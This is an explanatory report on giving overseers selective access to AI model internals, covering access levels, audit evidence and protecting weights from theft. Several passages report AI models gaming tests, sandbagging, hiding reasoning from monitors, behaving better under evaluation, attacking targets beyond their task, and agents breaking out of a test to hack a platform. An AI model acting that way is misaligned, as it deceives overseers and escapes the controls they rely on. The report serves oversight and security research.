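# Making powerful AI systems inspectable by authorised overseers and closed to everyone else

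## What the requirement asks for, and the terms it uses

An AI system has selective inspectability if its overseers can see what produces its answers and nobody else can. Overseers are the people and bodies entitled to inspect the system. The requirement is that powerful AI systems have this property.

The companies behind most of the strongest AI models keep them on their own servers. The public uses them through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. This arrangement is fairly good at closing the models to unauthorised people but bad at letting authorised overseers inspect them. An outsider checking whether a model is safe can question it and read the replies, but these are weak evidence if the model behaves differently under test.

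*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators should receive a model's activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect that the model behaves better in tests than in real use. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while handling an input. Recent models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better when an input looks like a test. Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning, but it may not show that the model has picked up on a test. Anthropic examined the activations of one of its own models and found signs of test awareness that were missing from the written reasoning.

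The developer has a reason to withhold activations and gradients. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these make a model easier to reverse engineer, perhaps to the point of recovering some of its weights. For example, suppose a layer only multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*, giving *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has *n* entries, then *n* independent pairs of *x* and *y* are enough to solve for *W* exactly, as with simultaneous equations. In a large model *n* runs to thousands, but every fragment of text yields a pair, so a few long documents might be enough. Real layers contain further steps, so this algebra doesn't work on them directly, and an evaluator need not see both *x* and *y* for every multiplication. Still, activations are evidence about the weights that produced them,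 and a rival could use that evidence too.

Charnock and colleagues still favour wider access. They think a leak through an evaluator is unlikely and expect safeguards to reduce the risk further. Apollo Research expects that sensitive tests could take place in isolated environments, but leaves the design of those environments to others. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, however, says that providers "will not grant such access", and that the result is an impasse. That is probably too absolute, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion, which leaves room for exceptions.

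### Internals and levels of access

A model's internals include its weights, activations and gradients. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. They are the most valuable of the internals because anyone who has them and the code to run them has the model. When a prompt arrives, the code turns it into lists of numbers and passes these through a series of layers, each of which combines them with its own weights. The intermediate results are the activations, and each input produces its own. Gradients measure how a result would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Developers use them in training to decide which way to move each weight, and an inspector can use them to find the inputs to which a model is most sensitive.

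A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself before answering. Unlike the other internals, it is in ordinary language, so an overseer can read it without special tools, though it may leave out part of what drives the answer. In a wider sense, the internals also include the code and the training records, which show, for instance, what data the developer used and what it filtered out. Charnock and colleagues treat this information separately from access to the model, which seems right because an evaluator could have all the weights and know nothing about the training data, or the reverse.

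Three terms describe an overseer's level of access to a model. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, with no view of the internals. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for example activations without weights. White-box access lets the overseer fully examine the weights, activations and gradients, and retrain the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

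Writers disagree about the boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning traces as black-box access and a view of activations as grey-box, whereas Apollo Research asks for activations as part of white-box access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report from the British defence institute RUSI, also count training data and development documents as white-box access. Because the terms vary, it is worth asking what the access included when a company announces that it gave an evaluator "grey-box access".

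### Overseers and unauthorised observers

The overseers closest to a model are the developer's own safety staff. There is also a small field of independent evaluators. Hurel and colleagues name Apollo Research, METR (which measures how much substantial work an AI system can carry out), the cybersecurity firm Irregular and the auditing institute AVERI. Governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Regulators are also overseers where the law gives them the right to inspect.

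An unauthorised observer is anyone without that entitlement who tries to see the internals. This could be a thief who wants the weights, a rival who wants the design, an attacker looking for a gap in the safeguards, a curious user, an employee exceeding their role, or another AI system.

Each party is entitled to see particular things and is an outsider to the rest. An evaluator entitled only to a model's activations is an unauthorised observer if it sees the weights. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. The developer can be an outsider too. If it sees an evaluator's test questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, and a good score on them will then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of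 external evaluation protect the evaluator's secrets particularly badly.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) made two demands that resemble this requirement, that AI algorithms be "transparent to inspection" and "robust against manipulation". To illustrate the first, they imagined a bank whose lending software turns down black applicants even though nobody told it their race. An auditor might discover that the software relies on applicants' addresses if its algorithm is a readable kind, but finding the cause may be nearly impossible if it is a complicated neural network. To illustrate the second, they imagined a scanner that searches airline luggage for bombs, and an adversary looking for a shape that stops the scanner from recognising a pistol placed beside it.

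These demands differ from selective inspectability in two ways. First, robustness against manipulation means that the scanner is hard to fool, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not discuss keeping anyone from looking inside it. An adversary who could read its internals would presumably find the shape that fools it sooner, but they do not make that connection. Second, "transparent" describes how intelligible an algorithm is, whoever is looking. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, uses the word in the same way when it ranks families of AI methods. Permission to look inside a system is separate from the ability to understand it, so an overseer with full white-box access may still fail to make sense of the numbers.

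People worried about releasing models to the public later raised the question of who should get what kind of access. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes a model as both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that does useful work. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, which Shevlane calls structured access. This requires controls on use, which determine who may do what with the system, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the controls on use. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an API.

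Shevlane doubted that a developer could get the same control by publishing some pieces of a model and holding back others. Researchers at Microsoft had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could get nothing out of it unless they found a substitute online, which gave them full use of the model. A developer also cannot take published information back, or stop its recipients from passing it on.

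The tool alone is not enough for oversight, though, because an overseer also wants to know how it works. Shevlane recognised this and asked how deeply outsiders could analyse a model before they learned enough to recreate it. For example, they might be allowed to study specific neurons (the single units within a layer), or only the activations of whole layers. The chapter leaves the question open but sketches two arrangements. Researchers could send in an analysis program for the developer to run, or the developer could give deeper access to people it trusts. Both leave the developer in charge of its own inspection. To address that concern, Shevlane suggests that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers.

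### Five properties, applied to one inspection

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, define structured transparency in terms of information flow. A system has it to the extent that it enforces rules set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. Their example of the ideal is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

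Ordinary disclosure has several problems. Once someone has a copy of the information, its owner loses technical control over it (the copy problem). The fact someone needs often comes with others they don't, as when a driver's licence shows a name and address to a barman who only needs to know that the customer is old enough (the bundling problem). Handing everything to a trusted third party creates another well-informed body that somebody must watch (the recursive oversight problem). Trask and colleagues wrote chiefly about personal data. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, applied the scheme to AI models and added the edit problem, which is that whoever holds the information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell.

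Trask and colleagues identify five properties of a well-controlled information flow. A hypothetical inspection shows what each would require. An evaluator wants to know how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The evaluator brings a thousand secret test prompts and a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and flags the pattern associated with "this is a test". The developer brings the model. They agree that the evaluator will learn only the share of prompts that the probe flags.

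*Input privacy* is the ability to process information without seeing it, and to have others process yours without revealing it to them. An envelope provides it for a letter. Here, the probe must run over the activations without the evaluator reading them, and the model must process the prompts without the developer reading them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports testing a Google DeepMind model on private prompts while keeping each side's secrets from the other. The test ran inside an enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts what it holds in memory.

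*Output privacy* means that the recipient cannot reverse-engineer the inputs from the result. A single percentage reveals little about the inputs, but a separate score for every prompt and every layer reveals more, especially if the evaluator may choose new prompts and run the probe again. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that output-privacy techniques could prevent such reverse engineering. The main technique they name, differential privacy, limits what a statistic can reveal about any one record among many. A model's weights are a single large secret rather than a collection of records, so it is not obvious how much of that guarantee applies to them.

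*Input verification* lets the recipient check where information came from, as a signature does on a letter. The evaluator needs to know that the model it is probing is the one the developer will release, not a better-behaved version. The developer needs to know that the probe is the program it approved, because a different program could copy the model's weights.

*Output verification* checks the processing itself, in this case that the agreed probe ran on all thousand prompts and that the percentage came from that run. Trask and colleagues compare it to a wax seal. Without it, someone could report a made-up number even if the model and the probe were genuine.

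*Flow governance* concerns who can change the arrangement. Everyone with a legitimate stake should have a guarantee that the information will be used only as agreed. In the example, the evaluator should not be able to widen the output from one figure to a full set of activations halfway through, and the developer should not be able to swap the prompts when the result looks bad. Requiring both to approve every change would prevent this. Bluemke and colleagues would let third parties, such as funding bodies, share control.

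The privacy properties conflict with the verification ones, because the easiest way to convince an evaluator that the right model ran is to show them the model. Trask and colleagues think newer cryptographic tools can ease this conflict, but they say the tools do not settle what the rules should be. A developer could enforce all five properties perfectly on an inspection designed to answer the wrong question.

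### From the most exposure to the least

Methods of selective inspection differ in how much of a system's internals the inspector sees. Legal powers to demand documents or entry can expose the most, because the authority may hold copies and be restrained only by a duty of secrecy. Permissions, split keys (which several people must combine to open anything) and logs let inspectors look at the material itself, but limit what they can see and record what they do. Inspectors in the developer's offices may see a great deal, but should leave with little beyond their findings and memories. A restricted interface lets the inspector send permitted queries and receive answers while the weights stay where they are. Sealed hardware goes further by hiding the computation from both sides and releasing only the agreed result. A zero-knowledge proof exposes the least, because it convinces an overseer that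 one statement about the model is true without revealing anything else.

The order is rough, since a carelessly built interface can leak more than a well-run office visit. Moving down it also limits what the overseer can investigate. An inspector who notices something odd in the developer's offices can ask to see another file, whereas a proof covers only the statement written down beforehand.

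## What overseers learn from each level of access

Until early 2024, outside audits of the leading AI models relied almost entirely on black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that such an audit can show that a model has a fault but cannot show that it has none. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on their guesses about which ones matter. They also see the system only as a whole, so if a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, they cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. When they find a fault, they learn little about its cause, and the developer's main remedy is to train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

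Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that auditors should get white-box access and company records for audits that need more scrutiny. The first recommendation is hard to object to. The second depends on how much each further level of access adds, and the evidence on that, most of it newer than their paper, is mixed.

### Outputs and reasoning traces

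Outputs are enough to show that a model can do something. If it writes a program that breaks into a test server, overseers don't need to see its activations to know that it can. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the model won't fail. If *n* prompts drawn at random from ordinary use produce no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 1,000 prompts, that bound is 0.3%, so a service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still fail 300,000 times a day. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a prompt that works, or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

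Black-box access varies considerably in quality. Charnock and colleagues include access to versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off the safety filters. These let an evaluator measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed, which the public version hides.

Reasoning traces help an overseer judge why a model did something. They can show whether a model that failed a dangerous task was unable to do it or chose not to. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an OpenAI study from March 2025 in which GPT-4o read the traces of a second model that was cheating on programming tasks during its training. In one case the second model worked out that the checks tested only whether the program finished, and wrote a line that always reported success. GPT-4o caught more cheating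 with the whole trace than with the actions alone. But when the researchers penalised the second model for its bad thoughts, it stopped writing them down and went on cheating. A clean trace is therefore poor evidence if the developer has trained the model on how its traces look, and an overseer needs the training records to find out whether that happened.

Traces are also useful after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the traces, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026). Developers usually hide raw traces from ordinary users, partly because rivals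 could train on them, so overseers need special permission to read them.

### Probabilities, activations and gradients

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Users see only the chosen tokens, but an evaluator who also sees the probabilities can measure rare behaviour with far less computation.

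If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a certain dangerous answer, an evaluator who can only repeat the question needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator who can also see the model's token probabilities needs only one pass. They feed in the dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of its successive tokens, for example 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001. This only works for wordings the evaluator has thought of, so it suits multiple-choice tests better than long plans. The probabilities also don't show why the model favours one answer over another.

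Gradients help evaluators find inputs that make a model fail. With an image classifier, an evaluator can calculate how the error would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, shift every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. Text is harder because a word cannot change by a small amount, but gradients still indicate which substitutions are worth trying. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one. An auditor with black-box access can do the same, but it would be more direct to use the closed model's own gradients, which its developer can compute.

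An overseer with access to activations can also change them in the middle of a computation and see whether the model misbehaves. Casper and colleagues call this a latent-space attack. Some faults, such as backdoors, may be easier to trigger this way than by searching for the right prompt, so overseers can be more confident in a model that withstands the attack. However, the test can be too harsh, because there may be no real prompt that produces the altered activations.

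Reading activations can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which outputs cannot. Casper and colleagues take the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it does not. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If no probe does better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and is therefore unlikely to tailor its answers to them. However, the probe may have missed information stored in a form it cannot read. A successful probe would not prove sycophancy either, since a model can represent a fact without using it.

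### Retraining and company records

Harmful abilities often remain in a model after developers try to remove them with further training. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which retraining a language model on a small number of harmful examples undid most of its safety training. An overseer who can retrain the model can find out which harmful abilities remain, and so which ones a thief could recover from stolen weights.

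Retraining also helps against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to say which ones did. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes on the activations, the second team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three honest models. After a further 80 person-hours in which it could also retrain the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

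The result is less discouraging for retraining than the score suggests. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored each underperforming model to its full ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. An overseer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be does not need that proof and can use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues caution that their artificial underperformers may be easier to unlock than a model that came to sandbag without being trained to. They also had only ten models, counting an easier trial round, and one team of auditors, so they do not estimate how often such methods work.

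Company records can tell overseers things that no amount of access to a model can. They can show whether the test questions were in the training data. They can also show whether the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) forbids a topic, in which case the model's silence on that topic is little evidence about its ability. The developer's own test results help outsiders decide what to examine and what to skip. Records can also reveal other models, such as one the company runs internally without safeguards, which an evaluator might never learn about even after examining every weight of the model provided. But the company writes its own records, and an overseer who cannot check them against logs or machines has to trust the company.

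### Grading the access and grading the audit

Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. They had in mind the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
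| AL1 | Questioning before release; snapshots from during training; versions that do not refuse; raw reasoning traces; filters on or off | Topics put into and left out of the training data; system prompt; the model's tools; the developer's statements about its own tests; safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; the filters' verdicts | Settings of the deployed system; detailed methods behind the developer's tests | At least 20 working days |
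| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits; retraining towards a goal the evaluator defines; the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data; full test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 working days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 where a release depends on the result. They consider AL2 feasible for the leading companies today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Time may limit evaluators more than access does. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was too little time to build new tests or rerun the ones that fail.

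*Frontier AI Auditing* instead grades how confident an auditor can be about a whole company. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, with rough estimates of costs and dates as of January 2026.

| Level | What the auditors need | What they could still miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning traces and logits; some internal documents; a few weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
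| AAL-2 | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of computing use and of decisions; staff interviews; months at least | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything; several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
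| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs throughout; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams; continuous | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

The recommendation is AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The AL and AAL scales are not equivalent. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model has the closest possible access to it, but this does not protect against the company hiding another model, so it falls well short of AAL-3. The main change from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is that auditors no longer have to trust the company not to deceive them, because they can catch it if it does.

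### Searching for a hidden objective

The most direct way to test the value of access is to hide something in a model and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, researchers led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that aim. Reward hacking means getting high marks in training by exploiting errors in the marking. Four teams who had not been told the aim then investigated the model, and three found it.

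A method with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99% could plausibly produce three successes among four teams. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. Even if access made no difference and each team was equally likely to be the one that failed, it would be the team with the least access one time in four. The same people also cannot play again once they know the answer.

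Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents AI agents that carry out such audits in place of people and can repeat them as often as needed. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and a version that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%.

In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published a larger comparison, *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests, or scepticism about laws on AI. They taught each behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour, which made 56 models in total. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of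 tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It had the target model continue pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, while a helper model supplied a wide variety of pieces. White-box tools helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best black-box tool. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the success rate with white-box tools was nearly four percentage points lower than with conversation alone. No tool helped much with the models that were hardest to audit.

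This counts against the simplest reading of Casper and colleagues, that more access means a better audit, but it weakens their case less than the figures suggest. The black-box tools that performed best need more control over the model's input than many public interfaces offer. The agent also used its tools poorly. For example, when the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, a white-box tool identified features (recognisable patterns in the activations) for competitive programming, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow the gap. They also warn that behaviours implanted by brief, narrow training may leave clearer traces in the activations than faults that develop gradually, in which case white-box tools would do worse on real models.

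### Access does not make a model legible

The main tools for interpreting a large model's activations are probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can name each one. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

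All of these methods sometimes find real things. For the model that was sceptical about AI laws, conversation alone identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14, but two black-box tools identified it in 15. Over the whole benchmark, the autoencoders gave little benefit, and their output needed several stages of filtering before it was usable. In the sandbagging contest, the probes correctly pointed to one underperforming model but raised false alarms about others, and the auditors found the readings hard to interpret and validate. Interpretability can therefore suggest where to look, but it cannot yet support a claim that a large model has no hidden aims. Casper and colleagues hoped for such assurances, though they acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to do such a thorough analysis at scale.

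Reasoning traces, which were supposed to be the legible part of a model's internals, are becoming less legible. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning compared with earlier models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which a trace contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

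OpenAI also measured how well models could control their reasoning traces when told to. When traces ran to roughly a thousand tokens, the older GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed instructions to alter its reasoning only 1.7% of the time. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, and 60.9% for Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra carried out some of its successful simulated attacks through a series of actions with no written reasoning.

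OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and judged Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. A later OpenAI study, summarised by Inc. Russia, found that in some tests the models with more control over their traces were no better at escaping a monitor. So the 60.9% measures an ability that Astra may seldom use. But in one evaluation Astra shortened its reasoning just because it learned that someone was monitoring it, without being told to hide anything. That is much closer to a real inspection, where a model may well know that overseers read its traces.

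The trend seems likely to continue. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated. Part of the cause is commercial, because long written reasoning uses computing time. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers list saving that time, along with design and training methods, among the reasons traces have become less transparent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports experts' fears that rivals will copy and extend a design in Astra that could eventually leave no readable reasoning. One of these experts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wants an industry standard on monitorability. A legal right to read reasoning traces would be of little use if developers could build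 models that do not write them.

### How far behavioural tests can go

Some people think outside auditors don't need access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues note that when Google lobbied on the EU's AI law in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. The claim was self-interested, but the *AuditBench* results lend it some support. Behavioural tests are also easy to repeat and put fewer secrets at risk. Anthropic has released Petri, a tool whose AI agents play out long scenarios with a model and flag worrying behaviour, so an outsider can test an idea in minutes. Anthropic reports that it and OpenAI have also tested each other's public models for harmful tendencies.

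Such tests can reveal serious faults. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated computer networks to see whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the testers spelled out that anything not listed was off limits, such attacks became much less common. The testers learned all of this by watching what the model did. The reasoning traces showed that Astra had often recognised the limits of its task before going past them, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

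The weakness of behavioural tests is clearest when results improve, because the tests cannot show why. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company, with help from Apollo Research, trained its o3 model to avoid covert actions such as withholding information that matters to a task. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model may have become more honest or better at recognising when it is being tested, and OpenAI acknowledged that the second could be distorting the figures. More tests of the same kind would not separate the two explanations.

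Behavioural tests are therefore enough to show that a model has a certain ability or fault. Retraining the model and testing versions without safeguards currently add more than activations do to estimates of the upper limit of its abilities. Overseers need company records to answer questions about the company itself. Activations are most useful when a model's good behaviour is itself in doubt, as when Anthropic found test awareness that did not appear in a model's written output. Even then, a worrying result is much easier to act on than a reassuring one, because a probe that finds nothing may have missed the problem.

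## What unauthorised observers gain from the same information

An overseer studies a model's internals to find out whether it is safe, but the same material is useful to thieves who want the weights and attackers who want the gradients. A rival can train its own model on the reasoning traces and use the code and training records to save research.

### Stolen weights

According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), building a leading model takes data, know-how and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture (the plan of the model's layers), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

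The thief also escapes the developer's controls. The developer can filter requests and close accounts on its own servers, but it can't do either with a stolen copy. The thief in effect has white-box access that the developer cannot withdraw, and can retrain the copy to remove most of its safety training. In *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of an industry group on AI security, Thiergart (2025) considers this much worse than losing expensive intellectual property.

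Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer capped outgoing data at one megabit per second, the theft would take about six months, which leaves time to notice it. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such caps, called egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

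An egress limit would obstruct overseers too. A model with 100 layers that passes on 10,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces two megabytes of activations for every token. A thousand-token document produces two gigabytes, which would take four and a half hours to send to an outside evaluator over the slow connection. An evaluator with many documents would have to analyse the activations where the model runs.

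RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Some thefts may have gone unreported. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

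RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Access controls; multifactor authentication; basic staff training |
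| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights only on servers; logs of all sensitive use; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights during use; four independent layers |
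| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" their attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

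The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Under a strict limit, every outside evaluator with white-box access would take one of very few places. To ease this problem, RAND suggests interfaces that let people work with the weights without being able to copy them, and both staff and overseers could use these interfaces.

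The levels measure only protection against the theft of weights. A company could reach SL4 and still have its research methods stolen, or fail to notice that someone had tampered with its model.

### Where developers stand in 2026

Nobody publishes an audited security level for the leading companies. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and disloyal staff but not a determined state. It notes that Anthropic has adopted some SL4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does this in its network, while SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

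The companies' commitments are fairly modest. In April 2026 Google DeepMind adopted a standard of "Security Level 2+" against misuse, which is SL2 plus protection from insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic fears falling behind if it takes on some commitments alone, but that it has not lowered its existing protections.

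Even basic protections can fail. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic in 2026. In March the company accidentally revealed information about its unreleased model Mythos Preview, and later that month it exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The commentary does not report any theft of weights. The April incident complicates the case for giving outside evaluators more access, because they would also be third parties with access.

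*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft plan for reaching SL5. The goal is for companies to have that option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of choosing to. The plan assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The model would run on a network with no outside connection, and its weights would sit in isolated zones of that network. Each zone would be confined to one building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. These zones, called "Weight Enclaves" in the draft, are whole sections of a network rather than parts of a processor.

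Only tested and signed code could run in these zones, and research on a model's activations would have to take place there. Evaluators would therefore need approval before using a probe on the model. This would protect the developer from malicious probes, but if the developer controls the signing, it could also block the evaluators' tools.

Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips lack some of the protections the plan needs and that private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues argue for public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. Still, a company planning only for its own losses has little reason to pay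 for protection against harm to everyone else.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes one developer's progress on security. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, though without matching physical protection, and planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It aims to complete a broader programme of security improvements by July 2027. But it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, so the most valuable models may exist before that protection is in place.

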